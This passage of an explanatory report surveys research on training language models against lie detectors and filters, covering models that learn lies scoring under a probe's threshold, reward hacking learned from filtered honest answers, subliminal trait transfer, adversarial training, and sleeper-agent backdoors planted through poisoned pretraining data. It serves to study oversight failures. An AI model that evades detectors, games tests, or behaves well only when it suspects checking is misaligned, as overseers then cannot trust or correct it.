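One of the two methods was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), an off-policy method that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in each fixed pair. The other was GRPO, which is on-policy. For this, Cundy and Gleave first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. The language model then wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model scored them.

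### The same labels, different models

Before GRPO or DPO training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers. With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to over 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

Cundy and Gleave looked more closely at three of the trained models, using 100 questions. The third column below follows from the formula for the labellers' choices:

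| Method | Detector's true positive rate | How often the labellers chose the lie | How often the trained model lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

In the last row, the labellers preferred the truth most of the time, yet the model almost always lied. Nearly all of its lies scored below the training threshold, so an output filter with the same threshold would have let them through. Users would have seen far fewer lies from the original model without a filter. But the detector didn't create the incentive to lie, since the labellers preferred any lie they had not been warned about.

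Many of the lies scored well above truthful answers on the probe but stayed under the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The model had learned to keep its lies under the threshold more thoroughly than it had learned to make them score like truthful answers.

### When lying should have stopped paying

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave give the average reward for lying when the model does not adapt to the detector. With t for the true positive rate, it is

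t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

The paper uses this to compare the detector with random spot checks, and does not derive a break-even point from it. But the truth always gets a reward of 1, and a lie gets 2 − 3t on average, where t is the detector's true positive rate, so lying gets a higher reward only when t is below one third. The labellers' choices give a similar threshold, since they prefer the average lie only when t is below about 38%.

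If the detector had caught lies at random, a model seeking reward should therefore have become honest at any true positive rate much above the break-even rate of a third. At 57%, the average lie would have earned 0.29 points. The model switched to honesty at about twice the break-even rate, which suggests that it had found lies that the detector misses. The low scores the detector gave its lies support this. The detector catches almost none of these lies, so each one earns nearly 2 points on average.

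Like the random errors in the simulations by Wong and colleagues, random spot checks would give the model no pattern to exploit. In a typical version of the experiment, the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers, and the experts would label about 54,600 of 120,000 answers. If they labelled the same number at random, they would catch 46% of lies, which is enough that the model would gain nothing by lying.

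The detector's advantage over random checks appears when lies are rare. If only a tenth of answers were lies, a cheaper detector would need about 18,000 expert labels, including those used to train it. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so the model would still benefit from lying.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how well expected reward predicts honesty. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a program is correct. Saying "correct" always earns b points, even when the program has a bug. Saying "buggy" earns r points, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, which it does with probability p. When a program is buggy, honesty should therefore earn more on average than bluffing if p × r is greater than b. Across seven conditions, covering programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started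 with p × r greater than b ended with the model mostly bluffing.

When honesty initially earned slightly less reward than bluffing, the outcome depended on whether the model could learn to earn the honest reward more often. On a logic task where honesty initially earned 95% as much as bluffing, all four runs with a real checker became less honest at first, then recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. In four other runs, honest answers were rewarded at random at the same initial rate, so the model could not improve its odds, and all four collapsed into bluffing. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model's lies passed the detector more often as training went on, so their average reward at the start was a poor guide to the final result.

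### Why trying many answers matters

When a model writes eight answers to one question, several of them may be lies, and the reward model may score some of these lies much higher than others. Under GRPO, the model can learn from these differences which lies score well and produce more of them, which gives it more examples to learn from.

DPO trains on one lie per question, written by another AI model. Questions, lies and verdicts vary together across the dataset, so it is hard to learn what made a particular lie succeed. The overall preference is much easier to learn. The DPO model in the table lied somewhat less often than the labellers chose lies, which fits this explanation.

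The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of exploration. Both methods used the same labels, but only GRPO had a separate reward model, which affected the results. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model directly on the true point values. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was around 60%, but only 35% when that rate was 88%, and almost none when it was near 100%. A good detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has few examples of them to learn from.

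With the stronger reward model, the detector had to catch more lies before GRPO produced an honest model. A more capable reward model could therefore make training against the same detector riskier. Cundy and Gleave doubt that recognition explains the whole effect, because when the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, lying rose from about 25% to 90% but recognition rose only from 35% to 55%. GRPO's feedback loop may account for some of the rest.

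### What the KL penalty preserves

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models told undetected lies about 90% of the time when the KL penalty weight β was below 0.05. Stronger penalties sharply reduced lying. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. DPO models trained with a detector of about that accuracy lied less than 10% of the time at every setting.

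The formula for the KL-penalised optimum may help explain why the KL weight, β, matters so much. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, which would multiply its odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only by about 7 at β = 0.5. These figures are rough because the reward model has its own scale.

A KL penalty protects honesty only if the starting model is honest, because it would also preserve a habit of lying. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties, so this protection may not be practical for the most advanced systems.

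### Larger models and a stricter judge

The original study used a single dataset. Its labels came from a formula based only on whether an answer was true and whether the detector had flagged it, so helpful and unhelpful true answers counted the same. The models trained with GRPO had at most 8 billion parameters.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, tested the effect of model size. They used the same dataset and labelling rule on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion, and again found that training produced mostly honest models if the detector caught enough lies. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. At true positive rates of 90% or more,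 the larger models told fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than before it.

Larger models also lied less to begin with, which accounts for part of the trend. The trend was weaker with less sensitive detectors, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant when the detector caught 70% of lies or fewer. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly.

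The change from honesty to lying was more gradual than in the original study. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this mainly to their method of holding the KL divergence fixed and to shorter training of the reward model. They did not test DPO, so their work does not show whether DPO's advantage holds for larger models.

They also gave GPT-4o stricter instructions for spotting lies and compared its verdicts with those under the original instructions. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies:

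| Stage of training | Lies found with the original instructions | Lies found with the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30% |
| After imitating the chosen answers | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

The gap grew from 6.5 points to 16.5. A person checked the 33 disagreements about the final model and sided with the stricter verdict in 28. So as the model learned to satisfy labellers who relied on a probe, it also told more lies that a separate judge missed, even though that judge played no part in training. The original study may therefore have undercounted lies, especially in its least honest models.

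### Which activations the probe reads

In both studies, the probe scored every answer using the original model's activations, even when a trained model had written it. This leaves open whether training had made lies harder to detect from the trained model's own activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked by fitting new probes to the trained models and running them there, and the rates of undetected lying hardly changed. This result is expected if the models evaded the detector through what they wrote. The detector had only labelled existing answers, so training would not have rewarded the models for changing their own activations.

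The same design can work in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for correcting its own doubtful claims, and scored the corrections with probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system, which also flags and corrects claims as the model writes, cut invented facts by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model inventing less on its own.

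Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found little evasion when a probe only labelled data. They used a probe to choose the least and most toxic of five answers to each prompt, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and newly fitted probes could still tell toxic answers from others. Labelling with a text classifier instead cut toxicity to 11%, but made it harder for new probes to detect. They ran each condition only once, and toxicity is much easier to see in text than lying is.

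*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a riskier design, in which training directly adjusts the model's activations to lower a probe's score. Models quickly evaded a frozen probe and kept the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards. This supports Nanda's guess that updating the probe makes the penalty more effective, but not the prediction that it eventually stops probes from working, at least over runs of this length. However, the models seldom refused harmful requests and often answered as if the request had meant something harmless.

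### Lies the detector was never trained on

A detector trained on one kind of data can wrongly flag many truthful answers of another kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a true positive rate of 90%, the usual detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of Llama's truthful answers and 1.9% of Qwen's. Detectors trained on a different set of lies wrongly flagged 3.7% of Llama's and between 43% and 67% of Qwen's. Experts would have to read the wrongly flagged answers, which would cancel most of the savings.

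A developer could save the experts' time by giving every flagged answer a negative reward. In the first study's preliminary test, lying increased again when the detector's true positive rate was above 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the model extra information about the detector. This effect did not appear in the follow-up, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers.

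The lies the detector missed are more worrying. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had the models write their own pairs of answers, most of the deceptive answers came from explicit instructions to deceive, but some models lied without being asked. The detector recognised the instructed lies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers caution that many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and that some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answer.

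If a detector caught only 9% of the lies that a model tells without being instructed to, those lies would earn an average of 1.73 points under the labelling rule, against 1 for the truth. A true positive rate measured mostly on instructed lies could therefore look high enough to be safe while the rule still rewarded spontaneous lies more than the truth.

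## Experiments that train only on examples that passed a filter

Most of the failures described so far got through because a detector missed them. Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because a model can learn a behaviour from examples that don't show it. Researchers have made a model game tests more often by training it only on honest solutions, and have passed a preference for cats to a model through lists of numbers. Filtering training data has worked far better at keeping a model from learning particular facts.

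### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test. A program can pass it only by treating that one input as a special case, and the researchers counted any such program as a hack. They prepared the training data in three steps:

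1. They added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the problem) that encouraged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing. Under this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem and picked one at random from those that a judge had passed as honest. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem. They also read through many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
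3. They trained the model on these examples without the system prompt.

The model then hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before training, although every training example was honest. When the researchers trained it on honest answers but left the system prompt in place, hacking became less common.

With the prompt in place, the model learns to stay honest despite encouragement to cheat. Without it, the model learns to write as though someone had encouraged it to cheat. In symbols, with x for the problem, c for the encouraging prompt and y for the whole answer, the examples come from

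p(y | x, c, y is honest)

and training pulls p(y | x) towards this distribution. The filter removes the hacks but keeps everything else that c changed about the model's answers. Filtered fine-tuning acts like reinforcement learning with a reward for passing only if the model wrote the examples under the prompt it trains on, which was not the case here.

The prompt changed the model's reasoning before each program, and the filter did not check that reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In a few, the model considered working around the faulty test but then wrote the correct program.

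Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the honest answers from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, hacking was more common after this training than after training with the prompt left in.

A reader of the post suggested why the direction might depend on the starting rate. The examples teach a model to think about passing the tests, and they also teach it not to act on the thought. A model that already thinks about the tests most of the time has little of the first lesson left to learn. Invented numbers reproduce the pattern:

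| | Thinks about passing the tests | Hacks when it does | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model A, trained with the prompt | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Model A, trained without the prompt | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Model B, before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Model B, trained with the prompt | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Model B, trained without the prompt | 70% | 25% | 17.5% |

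If this account is right, much longer training on the same examples might eventually reduce hacking in both models, because they would keep learning the second lesson after they had finished learning the first. The same reader expected this.

### Doubts about the result

Some hacks may have slipped through the filter, but the dataset was small enough for the researchers to check much of it by hand, and they published it. They first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasons and then picks one of two programs. That version needs no judge because the researchers know in advance which program is the hack.

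Another reader pointed out that filtering could change the mix of problems. If the filter mostly removes problems that invite hacking, then in the remaining problems, talk of hacking rarely leads to a hack, but training on that talk could still push the model towards hacking. Drawing ten answers per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are hacks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so most such problems stay in the dataset.

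In the post's most striking comparison, training on honest answers without the prompt that encouraged hacking produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. This is also the post's least reliable comparison, because the ordinary training kept that prompt. The model could therefore learn to hack when told to, and tests without the prompt would miss some of what it had learned. Training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking.

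The experiment also lacks a control that trains on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If suspicious reasoning causes the increase in hacking, this control should leave hacking roughly unchanged. Several readers asked for this test and expected the effect to mostly disappear, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. Azarbal later named two probable causes, the reasoning itself and a hidden imprint of the prompt on everything the model writes. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, and by 70% in the other models. The hidden imprint would then account for more of the effect in GPT-4o-mini than in the others. Azarbal also notes that in a related study by other researchers, stronger filters on the reasoning reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

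Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry that any procedure that makes a model reason more about hacking might increase hacking, however accurate the detector. They have since worked on the reverse procedure, which they call recontextualisation. The model writes answers under a neutral or discouraging prompt and is then trained on them under a more permissive one. Azarbal reports that this reduces the gaming of tests and scores, which supports the view that the mismatch between the two prompts matters as well as the honesty of the answers.

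### Traits that pass through numbers

The hidden imprint that Azarbal suspects has a name, *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design as they repeated it:

1. A *teacher* model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
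2. A filter discards any continuation with the wrong format or with anything in it besides numbers and separators.
3. A *student*, which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on the numbers that remain.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual control, a second student trained the same way on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. The filter is about as strict as a content filter can be, since a list of numbers cannot contain words about cats.

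Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why imitation could carry a trait in this way, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference between their outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

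Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

To this approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, whatever the text is about. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights. The argument doesn't strictly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. It also doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires.

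### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named them in 50% of answers at rank 32, but in only 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student named wolves in 13% of its answers when the researchers left out the default system prompt used in training.

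Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all of its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. The middle column below gives the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did:

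| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The small effects were detectable only because the researchers trained thousands of student models, and the largest often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, concluded that preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two larger models from different developers. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred tigers, Qwen named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4%. A shared base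 model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference for number sequences.

Azarbal and colleagues argued that a purely subliminal effect would not reach other base models, so the reasoning in the traces must explain at least part of their results across models. That inference is less certain because subliminal effects can transfer weakly between different models. However, their traces contained open discussion of the tests, which number lists cannot contain.

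Repeating this training doesn't seem to strengthen a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits over several generations, with each student model becoming the next one's teacher. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

### What a filter on single examples cannot catch

Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers transmits the trait. They counted how often a biased teacher began its continuations with each number, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that each number was independent of the prompt and its neighbours. In Pythia models, the artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers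 removed most of the effect.

When the frequency of certain features across the dataset carries the trait, no individual example is bad, so even a perfect detector that judges examples one at a time would have nothing to flag. A developer could find the evidence only by comparing the whole dataset with one from an unbiased teacher.

In another common form of training, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues screened out text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, but a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. When they limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from those tokens sharply reduced the transfer. A developer who screens only the text would still allow preferences to pass through the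 teacher's probabilities.

These studies mostly concern harmless tastes in small models, so they are weak evidence about how often a dangerous trait would spread in practice. Two other studies examine more serious effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden effect.

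### Filtering by outcome or by process

Azarbal and colleagues filtered by *outcome*. They kept an example if its final program was honest, regardless of how the model had arrived at it. A developer could instead filter by *process*, such as by examining the written reasoning or checking where the example came from.

A filter on the reasoning would drop examples in which the model plans to pass the tests, even if the program it writes is a legitimate solution. That should remove the visible part of the problem, but it also selects for reasoning that doesn't mention tests, some of which may come from a model that is aiming at the tests without saying so. The same objection applies to penalties on a model's chain of thought, and one of the researchers raised this tension in the discussion of the post.

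Filtering by source does not require detecting anything in the text. Another reader recommended treating everything a model wrote under a bad prompt as contaminated, at least for training models of the same family. Under this rule, Azarbal and colleagues would have had to discard all 146 examples. The rule would also have kept the students from picking up their teacher's preference for cats, if the developer knew about the prompt.

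The developer usually doesn't know what is wrong with the source, and can learn only part of it by testing the teacher. In experiments where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through differently written documents. Teachers trained on documents that stated the preference at the start were about as biased as those trained on documents that stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias. A teacher's measured behaviour therefore did not fully predict what its students would learn, and Tang and colleagues conclude that a developer also needs to examine the teacher's training data.

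Alex Turner, who co-wrote the reward hacking paper, thinks its experiment supports the view that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter replied that this combines two separate claims. Training on a correct answer clearly makes the written reasoning before it more likely. It is less clear that training also strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer, because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, and that change may strengthen a different computation. The experiment tests the first claim. Subliminal learning comes closer to testing the second, since the numbers contain no reasoning to copy, yet training on them can move the student towards the state that produced them.

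### Removing knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering out documents on dangerous biology would leave a model lastingly ignorant of the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each. Their test questions covered facts that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to biological threats.

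O'Brien and colleagues screened documents with a list of keywords. About 92% contained too few of the listed terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

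Both versions removed many harmless documents to miss few dangerous ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance on the dangerous subject. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the options can reveal the answer. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original benchmark, which has four options per question.

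The filter's main advantage appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo its effect by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous material. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but didn't undo the effect of filtering, because the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

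O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since the harmless substitute they used cost its makers over $200,000, including the test questions.

Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions, based on the abstracts of biology papers, that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking did reduce the models' ability to use the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two methods held up when the models were both trained further and given the abstracts.

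### Why facts are easier to remove than dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with two studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. In both studies, after safety training, it was sometimes easier to get harmful answers from the filtered models than from the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of the studies and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. The studies differ in model size, data and filters, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

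They propose an explanation that separates knowledge from *propensities*. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily work it out. A propensity, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge, so it can emerge from text that no filter would flag. Models may even need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid.

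Filtering is difficult for the coding assistant that tampers with its tests, because it needs to know how to edit a file and how its tests work both to tamper and to program honestly. A filter that removed its ability to tamper would also make it useless. Preventing the tampering requires changing which of its abilities the assistant uses, and almost any training example can influence that a little.

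*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to trace behaviours that a model acquired in fine-tuning back to individual documents. The researchers used several methods to estimate which documents were most responsible for each behaviour, but removing those documents generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random ones. Many of the behaviours also reappeared when the researchers trained on only a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that fine-tuning often brings out behaviour the model had already learned, so no small set of documents is responsible for it.

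Filtering can still work when a model learns a disposition mainly from examples of it. The same researchers found that their methods worked when narrow fine-tuning had made a model misaligned and they knew which data had caused it. An outcome filter was also enough in the arithmetic game described earlier, because the model had learned to cheat mainly by imitating the examples that the filter removed.

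## Experiments that train on the failures testers find

A developer who can't keep a bad disposition out of a model's training data can try to train it away afterwards. In adversarial training, testers look for failures and the developer trains the model on the ones they find. They repeat this until failures are too rare or take too long to find to justify another round.

Success on the testers' inputs can mean several things. Suppose the developer uses 300 impossible tasks to train the coding assistant to report the problem instead of tampering. The assistant may learn never to tamper, or only not to tamper on tasks that look like those 300. Or it may learn that such tasks are usually tests of its honesty, and go on tampering when it thinks nobody is checking. In all three cases it would get a perfect score on the 300 tasks, and probably on 300 more of the same kind. Impossible tasks of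 a different kind would reveal whether it had learned not to tamper only on familiar ones. To find out whether it behaves well only when it suspects a test, the developer would need tasks that the assistant takes for real work.

### Training a filter on testers' examples

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a filter on failures that testers found. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction continued a story by one sentence. A classifier rejected any continuation in which a character seemed to be injured, and the system then drew another. Adversarial training changed only the classifier, and the model that wrote the stories was never trained on the classifier's decisions.

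The first classifier was trained on about 166,000 human-labelled excerpts. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier failed to flag. In the second, a language model paraphrased those continuations, and in the third, contractors used a tool that suggested edits. Each new classifier was trained on the same number of excerpts, with the testers' examples replacing some of the ordinary ones, so any improvement came from better examples rather than more data.

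Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to find one failure:

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Contractors still found failures, but took about twice as long to find them. The failures also seemed less severe, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

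These were mostly the kinds of failures the classifier had trained on, because the contractors used the same methods before and after. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they searched differently and found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. So some of the measured improvement may be specific to how the contractors searched.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether training had created new blind spots, which few later studies have done so directly. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had existed from the start. One would expect this from the design, because the classifier was trained only to give the right label and got no reward for letting an injury through. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, by contrast, a model earned extra reward for every hack that got past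 the detector.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Both the first and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations in a random sample. Both used a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many ways and the system could generate another continuation when one was rejected. The low failure rate in normal use therefore came from the strict threshold. Adversarial training helped against people who were trying to cause a failure.

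Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an account of the project, gives the researchers' explanations for the failures that remained. They had retrained the classifier only a few times, on large batches. They had also asked contractors to aim for the lowest possible scores, which encouraged borderline cases that taught the classifier little about obvious injuries. Other failures occurred because the classifier misunderstood the story. In one story, a crate will crush a character's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the classifier passed a continuation in which the timer runs out. A more capable model would probably catch that failure, but it would not fix the instructions that steered contractors toward borderline cases.

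For one scene in the same account, the only continuation that passed the classifier was an author's note, which contains no injury because it is outside the story. The writing model had learned nothing from the classifier, so selection alone must have favoured the note, although Astral Codex Ten describes it as a workaround that the model had discovered.

### A trigger that the testers do not know

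Ziegler's contractors could type anything they liked, and the failures they sought did not depend on a secret phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied the harder case by giving models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, describes the simplest version, in which the model repeats a hateful phrase if a certain tag precedes the user's prompt and otherwise answers normally. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of the three succeeded.

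For the adversarial training, the researchers searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour became less common on such prompts, but the real trigger still caused it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the models learned to recognise their triggers better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this only as a possible effect of adversarial training.

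Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains its trigger and on 5% of prompts that contain something similar. Testers who don't know the trigger find only the failures on similar prompts. Training can remove these failures by making the model less inclined to misbehave at all, or by teaching it to tell the real trigger from imitations. Because the real trigger never appears in training, no training example favours the first change over the second. If the model makes the second change, it still misbehaves every time the trigger is present, but testers no longer see the failures that could have warned them.

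In this example the training removes the visible failures that would have led the testers to the hidden one, though it adds no hidden failures. A developer who looked only at the falling failure rate would conclude that the model had become safer.

The replication complicates the claim that backdoors survive safety training. Its researchers planted backdoors in two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tried two kinds of supervised training to remove them. One used ordinary good answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate, which change how the model responds to almost everything. Some backdoors came with training on answers that the model had written after reasoning privately, with the reasoning then deleted:

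| Model and how the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary good answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, answers written after reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, answers written after reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

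Backdoors planted with the help of reasoning were easier to remove, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had found. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built. So whether a backdoor survives depends on details that have little to do with safety, and the *Sleeper Agents* result does not hold for every model with a hidden trigger.

However, "gone" in the table means only that the trigger had stopped working. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought it was fixed. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it did not test the finding about better recognition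 of triggers.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the later stages of training. Researchers poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens on which they first trained a 4-billion-parameter model, then turned it into a command-line agent using only clean data. With an ordinary-looking trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 92.7% of the time. With a rare, conspicuous trigger, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time. On clean prompts, the harmful behaviour appeared in 0.0% of samples, so testers using normal prompts would have had no failures to train on. This study did not use adversarial training either.

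### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour in tasks

A model can also learn a trigger that nobody planted. If developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, it may also start to lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies and found that the misbehaviour often survived in contexts that resembled the original bad data.

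One of their experiments follows the usual order, in which a developer notices the problem and then trains the model on good behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. Misaligned answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. But when they added a system prompt with instructions to format answers like code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

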